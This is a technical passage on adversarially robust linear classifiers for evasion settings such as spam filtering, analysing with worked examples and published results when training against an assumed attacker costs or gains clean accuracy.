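The proof first uses the fact that the attacker can always subtract $z$ from every malicious example and add it to every legitimate one. This leaves two normal classes with means $\mu-z$ and $-(\mu-z)$, and no classifier, linear or not, separates them better than Fisher's discriminant for those means. The proof then shows that no permitted change lowers a malicious example's score under this discriminant by more than subtracting $z$ does, so the discriminant reaches at least this accuracy against every attack. A linear classifier is therefore optimal, and the attacker can do no better than to use the same $z$ for every example. But when the attacker could change a few features without limit, Delgosha and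 colleagues needed a nonlinear classifier on the same distribution.

Bhagoji and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error that holds for any distribution. If the attacker can turn a malicious example and a legitimate one into the same input, a classifier can label at most one of the two correctly. The bound comes from pairing up as many such examples as possible, and they prove that some classifier attains it.

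These weights maximise accuracy, but minimising the hinge loss, as an SVM does, gives the same boundary here. For a given spread of scores, any loss that falls as the score improves is lowest when the average worst-case score is highest, so the best direction for the weights is the same for every such loss. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) reports the same agreement for various convex losses. The SVM's penalty on squared weights can turn the boundary further, but not if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, because the penalty then depends only on the spread of the scores.

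### One strong feature and twenty weak ones

With identity covariance, the features are independent and each has variance 1. An attacker who can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ moves every mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$, or to zero if the mean is already within $\varepsilon$ of it. The best weight on feature $j$ is its mean after this shift.

The example has 21 features, one with a mean of 1 and twenty with means of 0.3. In each row of the table, the prepared classifier uses the best weights for that row's $\varepsilon$, and the unprepared one uses the best weights for clean data.

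| $\varepsilon$ | Strong feature's weight | Each weak feature's weight | Clean accuracy, prepared | Attacked accuracy, prepared | Attacked accuracy, unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 95.1% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 93.7% | 82.0% | 79.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 33.8% |
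| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.6% |

Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 barely reduces clean accuracy. With identity covariance, clean accuracy is $\Phi(\|\mu\|\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and $\mu$, and the cosine hardly changes near zero. The angle is 8° at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 24° at 0.2 and 53° at 0.3. By 0.3 the weak features have dropped out, although together they provide more evidence than the strong one (their squared means add up to 1.8, compared with 1). The boundary then stays fixed until $\varepsilon=1$, where the classifier becomes constant.

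When the attacker's limit $\varepsilon$ is small, the gains under attack are also small. Preparing for attack is worthwhile at $\varepsilon=0.1$ only if at least about 42% of the inputs are altered, and at $\varepsilon=0.3$ only if at least about 54% are.

An attacker who can change some features without limit can reduce clean accuracy less than one who can change every feature by a limited amount. If the attacker can set only the strong feature to any value, the best linear classifier uses the twenty weak features and has a clean accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{1.8})$, or 91.0%, which is higher than when the attacker can change every feature by more than 0.25. Its accuracy under attack is also 91.0%, because it ignores the strong feature. If the attacker can instead set all twenty weak features to any value, the best linear classifier uses only the strong feature and has a clean accuracy of 84.1%,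 the same as with a cap of 0.3 on every feature.

The comparison depends on the designer knowing which feature is at risk, because no linear classifier beats a constant classifier if the attacker can pick any of the 21 features.

Dan and colleagues give a more extreme pair of cases, again with identity covariance. In one, all $d$ features have a mean of $6/\sqrt d$. In the other, a single feature has a mean of 6 and the rest carry no information. On unaltered data, the best classifier in either case makes about one error in a billion. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $6/\sqrt d$ can remove all the evidence in the first case. In the second, with 100 features, the attacker can only lower the one useful mean from 6 to 5.4, which raises the error to about three in a hundred million. The best classifier in the second case is the same with or without the attack, so training for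 the attack loses no clean accuracy.

If the attacker instead has unlimited control of one known feature, the order reverses. When the evidence is spread over 100 features, losing any one of them hardly matters, but losing the only useful feature leaves nothing to classify with. A designer can't determine from clean error rates alone which of these situations he is in.

### Turning the boundary and shifting it

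Preparing for an attack can turn the boundary by changing the ratios between the weights, or shift it by changing the offset, and these two effects have different causes. In the 21-feature example, a cap on the change to each feature turned the boundary because it erased a larger share of the weak means than of the strong one. When the covariance is the identity, a limit on the Euclidean length of the change doesn't turn the boundary, because the most damaging change points from one class mean to the other and so shortens $\mu$ without changing its direction.

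Whether the boundary shifts depends on which classes the attacker can alter and on how common each class is. Suppose the legitimate mean is at −1.5 and the malicious mean is at 1.5 on the line between them, and the attacker's changes are limited to a Euclidean distance of 1. The table gives the threshold as a position on this line, and the classifier flags everything above it.

| Malicious share | Assumed attacker alters | Threshold | Legitimate flagged | Unaltered malicious missed | Clean accuracy |
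|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nothing | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 50% | both classes | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 50% | malicious only | −0.50 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 90.9% |
| 20% | nothing | 0.46 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | both classes | 1.39 | 0.2% | 45.5% | 90.7% |
| 20% | malicious only | 0.19 | 4.5% | 9.6% | 94.5% |

Clean accuracy doesn't have to fall as the assumed attacker gets stronger. When the classes are equal in size, an attacker who can alter examples from both pulls the boundary equally in each direction, so training against this attacker doesn't reduce clean accuracy. An attacker who can alter only malicious examples is weaker, but training against that attacker lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while raising accuracy under attack from 81.2% to 84.1%.

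When malicious examples are rarer, the order changes. An attack on both classes makes them harder to tell apart, so the classifier relies more on the fact that most examples are legitimate. This raises its threshold so far that it misses almost half of the unaltered malicious examples. An attack on malicious examples alone has the same upward effect on the threshold but also pushes it down, and the two effects nearly cancel. For a filter whose mail is mostly legitimate, assuming that only spammers edit their messages is therefore more realistic and, in this example, reduces clean accuracy less.

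A cap on each feature usually turns and shifts the boundary. Suppose the attacker in the 21-feature example can change each feature by up to 0.3, but only in malicious examples. The best weights are then the same as for a cap of 0.15 on both classes, and the threshold moves towards the legitimate class. Turning the boundary lowers clean accuracy from 95.3% to 94.7%, and shifting the boundary lowers accuracy further to 92.2%. If the attacker could alter both classes, clean accuracy would be 84.1%, and turning would cause all of the loss.

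The free-range and restrained attackers modelled by Zhou and colleagues affect the boundary differently. If a restrained attacker can move every feature the same fraction of the way to its legitimate mean, the malicious mean moves straight towards the legitimate mean and the boundary only shifts. A free-range attacker whose features have similar ranges can lower each feature by a similar amount, much as under a cap, so the boundary both shifts and turns.

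A simplified comparison is between an attacker with a per-feature cap and one who moves the malicious mean proportionally. It leaves out the narrower spread that both original attacks produce. Each row uses the 21 features, with the two attackers chosen so that the prepared classifiers have the same accuracy under attack.

| Attacked accuracy | Cap on each feature | Clean accuracy | Share of the way to the legitimate mean | Clean accuracy |
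|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.1% | 0.3 | 92.2% | 35% | 92.4% |
| 75.8% | 0.6 | 83.1% | 58% | 87.7% |

In each row, both classifiers flag the same share of legitimate examples, because the best threshold balances false alarms against altered malicious examples that get through. They can differ only in how many unaltered malicious examples they catch. In the first row, both catch more than 98%. In the second, the classifier trained against the cap has lost all twenty weak features and catches 90.3%, while the other catches 99.6%. This may partly explain why the free-range and restrained models performed almost equally well on Spambase but not on webspam.

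### When the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that a trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy exists in a simple setting. They attribute it to robust classifiers learning different features from standard ones. In the 21-feature example with a cap of 0.3, the robust classifier likewise uses one feature, while the standard one uses all of them. The Euclidean example with classes of equal size shows that the trade-off doesn't occur in every setting.

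Bhagoji and colleagues overlook this exception when they write that the best classifier for Gaussian data differs once the attacker has any budget, and that this immediately establishes a trade-off. By their own formula, the boundary stays the same for every budget up to $\|\mu\|$ if the limit is Euclidean and the covariance is the identity. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* makes the stronger claim that no classifier minimises both kinds of error when the classes are unequal in size. The last three rows of the threshold table show why class size matters.

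An exact condition for Euclidean attacks comes from Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. A linear transformer is a simplified version of the neural network behind language models. It reads a set of labelled examples and then classifies a new input. Since its output is linear in the new input, the theorem is in effect about linear weights. With unlimited data, the best weights are

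$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2=\varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the second equation determines the number $\tau$, which rises with the limit $\varepsilon$. In effect, the designer adds the same amount of imaginary noise to every feature.

Kumano proves that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy exactly when $\varepsilon$ is above zero and the directions that carry evidence have at least two different noise levels, meaning that $\mu$ has components along eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with different eigenvalues. If all these directions have the same noise level, the added noise shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the boundary does not move. Identity covariance is one such case, but the noise in directions that carry no evidence can take any value.

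The theorem requires that the classes have equal size and that the attacker can alter both. The limit must be smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$, since otherwise the attacker could erase all the evidence. The network needs at least as many layers as there are noise levels in the evidence. Kumano also assumes a smooth loss, so the theorem covers the logistic loss but not the hinge loss. The smoothness condition matters little for the direction of the weights, because the earlier argument about losses also applies to the hinge loss.

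Two features are enough to show a large effect. The first has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without an attacker, the best weights are 7.5 and 1, because the first feature is small but reliable, and the accuracy is 96.4%. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5 on the attacker, $\tau$ is 0.7 and the weights are about 0.41 and 0.59. Clean accuracy falls to 88.4%, while attacked accuracy rises from 38.4% to 72.4%. The first feature is unreliable under attack because the attacker can move it by up to 0.5, which is more than its mean.

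If the designer divides each of these two features by its standard deviation and then sets a Euclidean limit, both have the same noise level and the boundary doesn't turn. More generally, Bhagoji and colleagues say that features become unreliable under attack when the norm that limits the attacker doesn't match the one that describes the noise. But a designer can't avoid the loss by rescaling, because the limit has to describe what real attackers can do. If they can change every word count by 2, the limit is 2 for rare and common words alike.

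Kumano also tested more conventional transformers on image classes not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. These networks are not linear and the images are not Gaussian, so the results illustrate the trade-off but do not test the condition.

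### When a permitted change alters the true label

Every calculation so far assumes that an altered example keeps its original label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) defines a "consistent" attack as one that changes the classifier's answer and leaves the true score unchanged. The true score determines how likely an input is to be malicious. If that score is linear with weights $w_\star$, a consistent change $d$ must satisfy $w_\star\cdot d=0$.

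Such an attack exists for an example $x$ exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\min_\nu\|w-\nu w_\star\|_*\ \ge\ |w\cdot x| .$$

Without the restriction, the condition would be $\varepsilon\|w\|_*\ge|w\cdot x|$. The minimum over $\nu$ removes as much of the true weights from the classifier's weights as possible, so only the part that the classifier gets wrong makes it vulnerable to consistent attacks. This strict definition also excludes changes that make an input slightly more or less likely to be malicious without changing which label is more likely. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat the error under consistent attacks as a lower bound on the error that label-preserving changes can cause, and the usual attacked error as an upper bound.

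In the 21-feature example, the true weights are the means, and the classifier trained on clean data uses exactly these weights. No consistent attack on it exists, because any change that lowers a message's score also makes the message more likely, judging by the features alone, to be legitimate.

The classifier trained against a cap of 0.3 uses only the strong feature. An attacker can lower that feature by 0.3 and raise each of the twenty weak ones by 0.05, which leaves the true score unchanged and does as much damage as any permitted attack. The table gives both classifiers' accuracy when the cap is 0.3.

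| Training | No attack | Consistent attacks only | All permitted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 95.3% | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| Cap of 0.3 on each feature | 84.1% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

The classifier that is more robust to all permitted attacks is much less robust to consistent ones. Which column matters depends on what the label means. If the label describes what an input now looks like, as with a photograph of an animal, changes that alter the true score may turn the input into a real example of the other class, and a classifier that changes its prediction to match is correct. If the label describes where the input came from, an altered spam message is still spam however innocent it looks, and a filter that lets it through is wrong. The last column is therefore the right one for most evasion.

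An attacker can change a message so much that it no longer does harm, as when a spammer deletes his sales pitch. The restrained model excludes such changes, but a designer who uses an unrestricted model gives up clean accuracy to catch messages that hardly matter.

The clean-data classifier has no consistent attacks only because the designer knows the true weights. Vilucchio and colleagues consider a classifier whose weights are randomly misaligned with the true ones, and an attacker with a fixed limit on either the Euclidean length of the change or the change to each feature. They calculate that the probability that a given input is open to a consistent attack approaches 1 as the number of features grows. Any error in estimating the weights would therefore matter more in high dimensions.

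### Effects on subgroups

An average can also hide large differences within a class. Suppose a spam filter uses one feature that always indicates spam and another that happens to accompany spam in most of the training mail, such as a topic many spammers are writing about at the time. The second feature is called spurious because it may indicate the wrong class in other mail. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study this case with Gaussian features in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They train a linear classifier on clean data, alter all the training examples by the most damaging change for that classifier, and train a second classifier on the altered examples.

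They find that a small cap on the change to each feature can make the second classifier depend less on the spurious feature. This happens over a wide range of settings when the spurious feature agrees with the label only moderately often. When the spurious feature almost always agrees with the label, adversarial training reduces the dependence only if the genuine feature separates the classes better, and increases it if the spurious feature does. Limiting the Euclidean length of the change gave no consistent improvement.

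Much of this happens because a cap reduces every feature's mean by the same amount, so the weaker feature loses a larger share of its evidence. The table gives the best linear classifiers for two invented cases, calculated for the full worst case instead of the two-stage procedure. The genuine feature has a mean of 1, both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the minority consists of the examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. All accuracies are on unaltered data.

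| Spurious feature | Assumed cap | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, agrees in 80% of examples | none | 90.0% | 72.7% | 86.5% |
| Mean 1, agrees in 80% of examples | 0.3 | 89.0% | 75.9% | 86.4% |
| Mean 2, agrees in 95% of examples | none | 98.1% | 28.0% | 94.6% |
| Mean 2, agrees in 95% of examples | 0.3 | 98.7% | 8.4% | 94.2% |

Overall clean accuracy barely changes in either case. In the first case, accuracy on the minority rises by about three percentage points, and the robust classifier would be more accurate even without an attack if both groups were equally common in new mail. In the second case, the robust classifier misclassifies more than 90% of the minority.

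Wang and colleagues checked their formulas on artificial data with two features. Ordinary adversarial training, which recalculates the changes at every step, gave a similar pattern. The team did not test real data, where it is hard to measure how well each feature separates the classes. A designer with labelled subgroups can skip that measurement and compare the two classifiers' clean accuracy on each group.

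## Clean accuracy when training data are limited

Training against an assumed attacker can raise clean accuracy when the training sample is small. Each weight is then an estimate that partly reflects chance patterns in the sample. The training shrinks the weights, and clean accuracy rises if it shrinks the part due to chance more than the part due to real differences between the classes. A designer who knows the exact distribution of both classes can't gain clean accuracy this way, because he already has the best classifier for unaltered data.

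### One useful feature among 1,000

Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1 within each class. The first has a mean of 1 in malicious examples and −1 in legitimate ones. The other 999 have a mean of zero in both classes and carry no information about the class. The designer knows the variances but not the means, and has 100 training examples. He multiplies each example by its label (1 for malicious, −1 for legitimate), averages the results and uses the averages as weights. If these averages equalled the true means, the classifier would be the best possible.

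Each average is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so the first weight is close to 1 and the other 999 are around 0.1 in size. The squares of those 999 weights add up to about 10. The weight vector therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.3, and clean accuracy is $\Phi(1/3.3)$, or 62%. Using the first feature alone would give $\Phi(1)$, or 84%.

If the designer assumes an attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ in either class, he moves each mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$, as with a known distribution, or sets it to zero if it is already within $\varepsilon$ of zero. At $\varepsilon=0.35$ the first weight falls to about 0.65. The averages of the 999 useless features differ from zero only by chance, and the largest is typically about 0.34, so nearly all of these features get zero weight and clean accuracy rises to 84%. Without shrinking, the designer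 would need far more data to come close, reaching 76% with 1,000 examples and 83% with 10,000.

The last column of the table gives clean accuracy in a second case, where all 1,000 features are useful but weak. Each has a mean of 0.032, so together they hold as much information as the single strong feature.

| $\varepsilon$ | Useless features kept (first case) | One strong feature | 1,000 weak features |
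|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 317 | 72% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 45 | 82% | 55% |
| 0.35 | 0.5 on average | 84% | 51% |

Without shrinking, the two cases are equally hard. Shrinking helps in the first case, but in the second it removes real evidence along with the noise, and at 0.35 it leaves almost nothing.

The gain in the first case doesn't depend on there being an attacker. A designer who has never heard of evasion could look for weights close to the averages $u$ while penalising the sum of their absolute values:

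$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w-u\|_2^2+\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

The solution is exactly the same set of shrunken weights. The best $\varepsilon$ for clean accuracy depends on the sample, not on how much a spammer can alter messages. With 10,000 examples, the errors in the averages are about 0.01, and $\varepsilon=0.035$ is enough to remove them. Collecting more mail doesn't limit what a spammer can do, so an $\varepsilon$ tuned for clean accuracy on a small sample is a poor guide to how strong an attack to expect.

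Other assumed attackers have different effects on the first case:

- A limit on the Euclidean length of the change again doesn't turn the boundary, so accuracy stays at 62%.
- A limit of 2.5 on the total change caps the largest weight at about 0.2. That mainly affects the one useful feature, and accuracy falls to 53%.
- A restrained attacker who moves every feature the same share of the way to its legitimate mean doesn't turn the boundary either, so he doesn't help the designer find the useful feature.
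- A free-range attacker with $C_f=0.3$ does help, if the ranges run from the 0.01 to the 0.99 quantile. He closes any gap of less than about 0.7 between the class means of a useless feature, which removes nearly all of them. With the threshold halfway between the remaining means, accuracy is about 80%. It would be 84% if the attack on malicious examples didn't also shift the threshold.

An SVM doesn't build its weights from class averages, so these figures illustrate the mechanism without predicting what an SVM would do.

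### Evidence from small training sets

In Globerson and Roweis's Spambase experiment, a classifier trained to withstand the deletion of features made fewer errors than a linear SVM even on unaltered mail. They trained on only 50 messages with 57 features, used another 200 to choose settings, and tested on 300. They suggest that either the mail changes over time or the data are so sparse that the SVM overfits. Overfitting seems more likely, because there were fewer training messages than features.

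They seem to have tuned both methods on the same 200 messages, which is fair, but the robust method had two settings to tune, the constant $C$ and the number of deletions $K$, while the SVM had only $C$. They also tried only the usual Euclidean penalty for the SVM. An SVM with a penalty on the sum of the weights or on the largest one might have done as well as the robust method, so the experiment doesn't show that imagining an attacker is better than choosing a suitable penalty.

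The advantage in clean accuracy doesn't appear with more data. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 230 Spambase messages, and none of their settings raised clean accuracy by more than 0.005 on any of their four data sets. Their attackers shift feature values instead of deleting features, so sample size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) made a much larger comparison in *Robust Classification*, using 75 data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. They designed their robust SVM for measurement errors rather than attackers, but it is the same as the SVM for an attacker who can change each feature by up to a fixed amount in both classes. They split each data set into 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, then retrained with the chosen settings on the training and settings data combined.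 They repeated this with five different splits. On unaltered test data, the robust SVM was more accurate than the ordinary one on 37 data sets, less accurate on 19 and equally accurate on 19.

However, their "ordinary" SVM was a weak baseline. They removed the usual penalty on the weights because it can itself be derived from an assumed attack, and they wanted to avoid counting robustness twice. The baseline therefore minimised only the hinge loss and had nothing to tune, while the robust version's cap was tuned on the validation data and could be set to zero. When they compared the robust SVM with one that had a tuned penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, the average difference over the 75 data sets was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of 0.4.

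The table gives clean accuracy for five data sets where robust training gained a lot over the SVM without a penalty, and for Spambase.

| Data set | Examples | Features | SVM, no penalty | Robust SVM | SVM, penalty on sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 194 | 59 | 69.2% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Soybean (large) | 266 | 62 | 77.4% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Cylinder bands | 277 | 484 | 55.6% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
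| Arrhythmia | 68 | 279 | 56.9% | 70.8% | 61.5% |
| Hill-valley | 606 | 100 | 58.8% | 96.2% | 83.6% |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 92.9% |

On the first three datasets, training with an ordinary penalty does at least as well as training against an assumed attack. The lead on the arrhythmia data is six of 65 test predictions. Robust training has a large advantage over a tuned penalty only on the hill-valley data. On Spambase, with about 3,700 training messages, the choice of method makes little difference to accuracy.

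Bertsimas and colleagues also offer a rule for when robust training is worth trying. With $p$ features and a training accuracy of $a$ per cent for the method without a penalty, they recommend it if

$$\log_{10}p\ \ge\ 0.05\,a-2.5 .$$

With 10 features, the rule recommends robust training when training accuracy is 70% or less, and with 100 features when it is 90% or less. With 1,000 features, it always recommends robust training. The test of the rule used a version of the SVM that also allows for some wrong labels in the training data. On the 21 data sets that satisfied the rule, this version gained an average of 5.3 percentage points over the SVM without a penalty. On the other 54, it lost an average of 0.2 points.

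They chose the two constants by hand after looking at the same data sets, so the 5.3 points are probably optimistic. Compared with the SVM with a tuned penalty, the robust version gained only 0.5 points (standard error 1.1) where the rule applied and lost 0.7 points elsewhere. Their introduction gives the gain as 2.1 points, which doesn't match their results table. The rule may be more useful for deciding when a classifier needs some kind of regularisation than for deciding when it needs to be trained against an imagined attacker.

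### When more data make the classifier worse

If robust training helps by removing noise, its advantage should fade as the sample grows. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) show that more data can even make a robust classifier worse on unaltered inputs. They assume two normally distributed classes with independent features, and an attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ in both classes. The number of features is fixed while the number of examples grows. Their results concern the clean loss, which they measure as $-y\,(w\cdot x)$. Larger weights can lower this loss without limit, so they cap the size of each weight at $W$.

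They distinguish three strengths of attacker:

- If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with every feature's mean, each additional example lowers the expected clean loss.
- If $\varepsilon$ is slightly below the means, the loss first falls, then rises and finally falls again. The rising stretch gets longer without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches the means.
- If $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as every mean, the loss rises with each additional example once the sample is big enough.

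Consider the strong case with a single feature, whose estimated mean is $u$. The average worst-case training loss is $-wu+\varepsilon|w|$, so training gives the feature the largest permitted weight, with the sign of $u$, if $|u|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, and a weight of zero otherwise. When the true mean is below $\varepsilon$, the feature keeps its weight only if sampling error pushes $|u|$ above $\varepsilon$, which happens often in small samples and almost never in large ones. With more data, the designer is therefore more likely to drop the feature, because the estimate shows that the assumed attacker could erase it.

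The next table shows this with the expected clean accuracy for classes of equal size. The true mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the values Min and colleagues used in a simulation. A classifier with a weight of zero has an expected accuracy of 50%.

| Training examples | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=0.9$ | $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0% | 59.5% | 58.4% | 56.2% |
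| 10 | 67.0% | 64.9% | 60.7% | 54.1% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 69.0% | 63.2% | 50.1% |
| 1,000 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 50.0% |

The column for $\varepsilon=0.9$ should show the medium case, but accuracy there only rises. The published proof uses a formula that gives a feature a weight of the wrong sign, $-W$, when its estimated mean $u$ is positive but below $\varepsilon$. That weight doesn't minimize the worst-case training loss, because it gives a loss of $W(u+\varepsilon)$, while a weight of zero gives zero loss. With the correct weight, the clean loss falls steadily whenever $\varepsilon$ is below the mean, so only the weak and strong cases occur in this model, not the medium one.

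A medium case may still exist for other losses. In one simulation, Min and colleagues chose a threshold on a single feature to minimise the number of errors under attack. With a mean and standard deviation of 1 and $\varepsilon$ between 0.7 and 1, the clean error first rose and then fell as training data were added.

They also trained linear SVMs on two features, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. With more data, the clean test loss fell when $\varepsilon$ was at most 0.5 but rose when $\varepsilon$ was 0.7, which is still below the mean. The rise need not mean that the SVM made more mistakes. The two features are equally good, so the best boundary is the same for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, and with enough data clean accuracy should approach the best possible 92%. If the plotted loss is the hinge loss, as seems likely, it can rise because robust training shrinks the weights and brings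 the scores of correctly classified examples below 1.

An artificial problem whose boundary isn't a straight line shows that errors can increase as well as the loss. The data lie in $N$ columns, each with one malicious point at height $\mu$ and one legitimate point at height $-\mu$. The classifier chooses a separate threshold for each column and leaves it at zero where it has seen no data. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is more than $2\mu$ and the training data contain a column's malicious point. To protect that point, the classifier has to lower the threshold below $\mu-\varepsilon$, which is below the legitimate point too, so it misclassifies the legitimate point. Each newly observed column therefore adds one error, and the clean error rises from zero towards 50%.

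Throwing data away is not a sensible remedy in any of these cases. If clean accuracy falls as the sample grows, the designer has assumed an attacker who can erase the evidence that distinguishes the classes, and a small sample hid the effect of that assumption. The designer should check whether real attackers can do this.

### As many features as examples

A second group of results lets the numbers of examples and features grow together at a fixed ratio. This describes a filter with thousands of words and a few thousand messages better than assuming a fixed number of features and a growing sample. The errors in the weights don't average out in this setting, and their effect can be calculated exactly.

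Vilucchio and colleagues do this for normally distributed features whose labels come from a true linear rule. The attacker can alter examples from both classes within a norm limit. They let the limit shrink as the number of features grows, because otherwise every attack would succeed. If the limit caps the change to each feature, the ratio of the cap to the feature's spread has to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features.

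They calculate the usual attacked error with a formula they credit to Tanner and colleagues. When the labels contain no noise, the error depends only on the strength of the attack and the angle between the learned and true weights. Without an attack, the error is the angle divided by 180°, so an angle of 60° gives a clean error of 33% and an angle of 30° gives 17%. With noise-free labels, assuming an attacker during training can therefore raise clean accuracy only by reducing this angle, and any other penalty that reduced it by the same amount would raise accuracy equally.

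Their own results show that, with well-chosen regularisation, attacked error falls steadily as the number of examples per feature rises. This holds whether the attack is limited by a cap on the change to each feature or by the Euclidean length of the whole change. It doesn't contradict Min and colleagues, who held the assumed attack fixed and measured clean loss. Vilucchio and colleagues divide the remaining misalignment into two parts. The designer can remove one part by training better, but the other remains even for the best possible method, whose clean error falls roughly in proportion to the number of features per example but never reaches zero.

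They also study a classifier that sees $p$ features computed from $d$ hidden variables plus noise. The attacker changes the hidden variables. If $p$ is larger than $d$, the extra features in their model contain only noise. The attacker can't change those features, whereas in the 1,000-feature example he could change the useless features as easily as the useful one. They find that extra features can improve overall robustness but may make particular inputs more vulnerable, and that these trends can reverse when there are very many extra features.

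Two related calculations address clean accuracy more directly. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) worked out the exact trade-off between clean and attacked performance for linear regression, according to Min and colleagues. They too assumed a bounded attacker, and Vilucchio and colleagues scale the attacker's limit in the same way. This setting also produced the earlier finding by Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues that a penalty matched to the attack can improve both clean and attacked accuracy.

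These calculations describe the classifier at the end of training. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analyzes how the classifier changes during training by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each new example. The attacker can move any example by a Euclidean distance of up to $\delta$, the number of examples is proportional to the number of features, and training uses each example once. Sabelli's equations cover two normally distributed classes and mainly describe the attacked loss, which becomes predictable as the number of features grows, even though the individual examples are random.

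The most informative result is for least-squares regression with a single class. For an example with prediction error $r$, a gradient step on half the squared worst-case error does what an ordinary step would do, with a somewhat larger correction, and also pulls the weights towards zero with strength

$$\delta\left(\delta+\frac{|r|}{\|w\|}\right).$$

The pull is strong while the errors are large compared with the weights, and weakens as the model fits better. Sabelli shows that training therefore behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and ridge penalty. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression with a particular penalty.

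The attack also makes training harder to control. For ordinary least squares without noise in the labels, a small enough fixed learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the solution. Sabelli proves that no fixed learning rate guarantees this under attack. This is probably because even the best weights leave a worst-case error on each example, so the steps don't shrink to zero when the learning rate is fixed. A designer who compares clean accuracy with and without an assumed attacker should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each case, or he may blame robustness for a loss of accuracy caused by a badly tuned learning rate.

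### Small samples and unlimited changes

These theoretical results all assume a bounded attacker, so they don't directly apply to attackers who can change features without limit. It follows from earlier arguments that when a free-range attacker has $C_f=1$, the constant classifier minimises the training objective for any training set, so no amount of data helps. The same is true of a linear classifier facing an attacker who can set any one feature to any value. Delgosha and colleagues' bound on the number of examples for truncated classifiers does cover a few unlimited changes, but it concerns attacked error rather than clean accuracy.

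Training against an unlimited attacker can also raise clean accuracy if the attacker can change only some of the features. Suppose the designer in the 1,000-feature example knows that attackers can set 900 of the useless features to anything. He has to give those features no weight, which leaves 100 features and raises clean accuracy from 62% to 76%. If he instead assumes that attackers can only add to features, he has to set all negative weights to zero. This removes about half of the useless features and raises accuracy to 66%. Both gains depend on the useful feature keeping its weight. If it is one of the 900 features that attackers control, only 100 useless features remain and accuracy is 50%.
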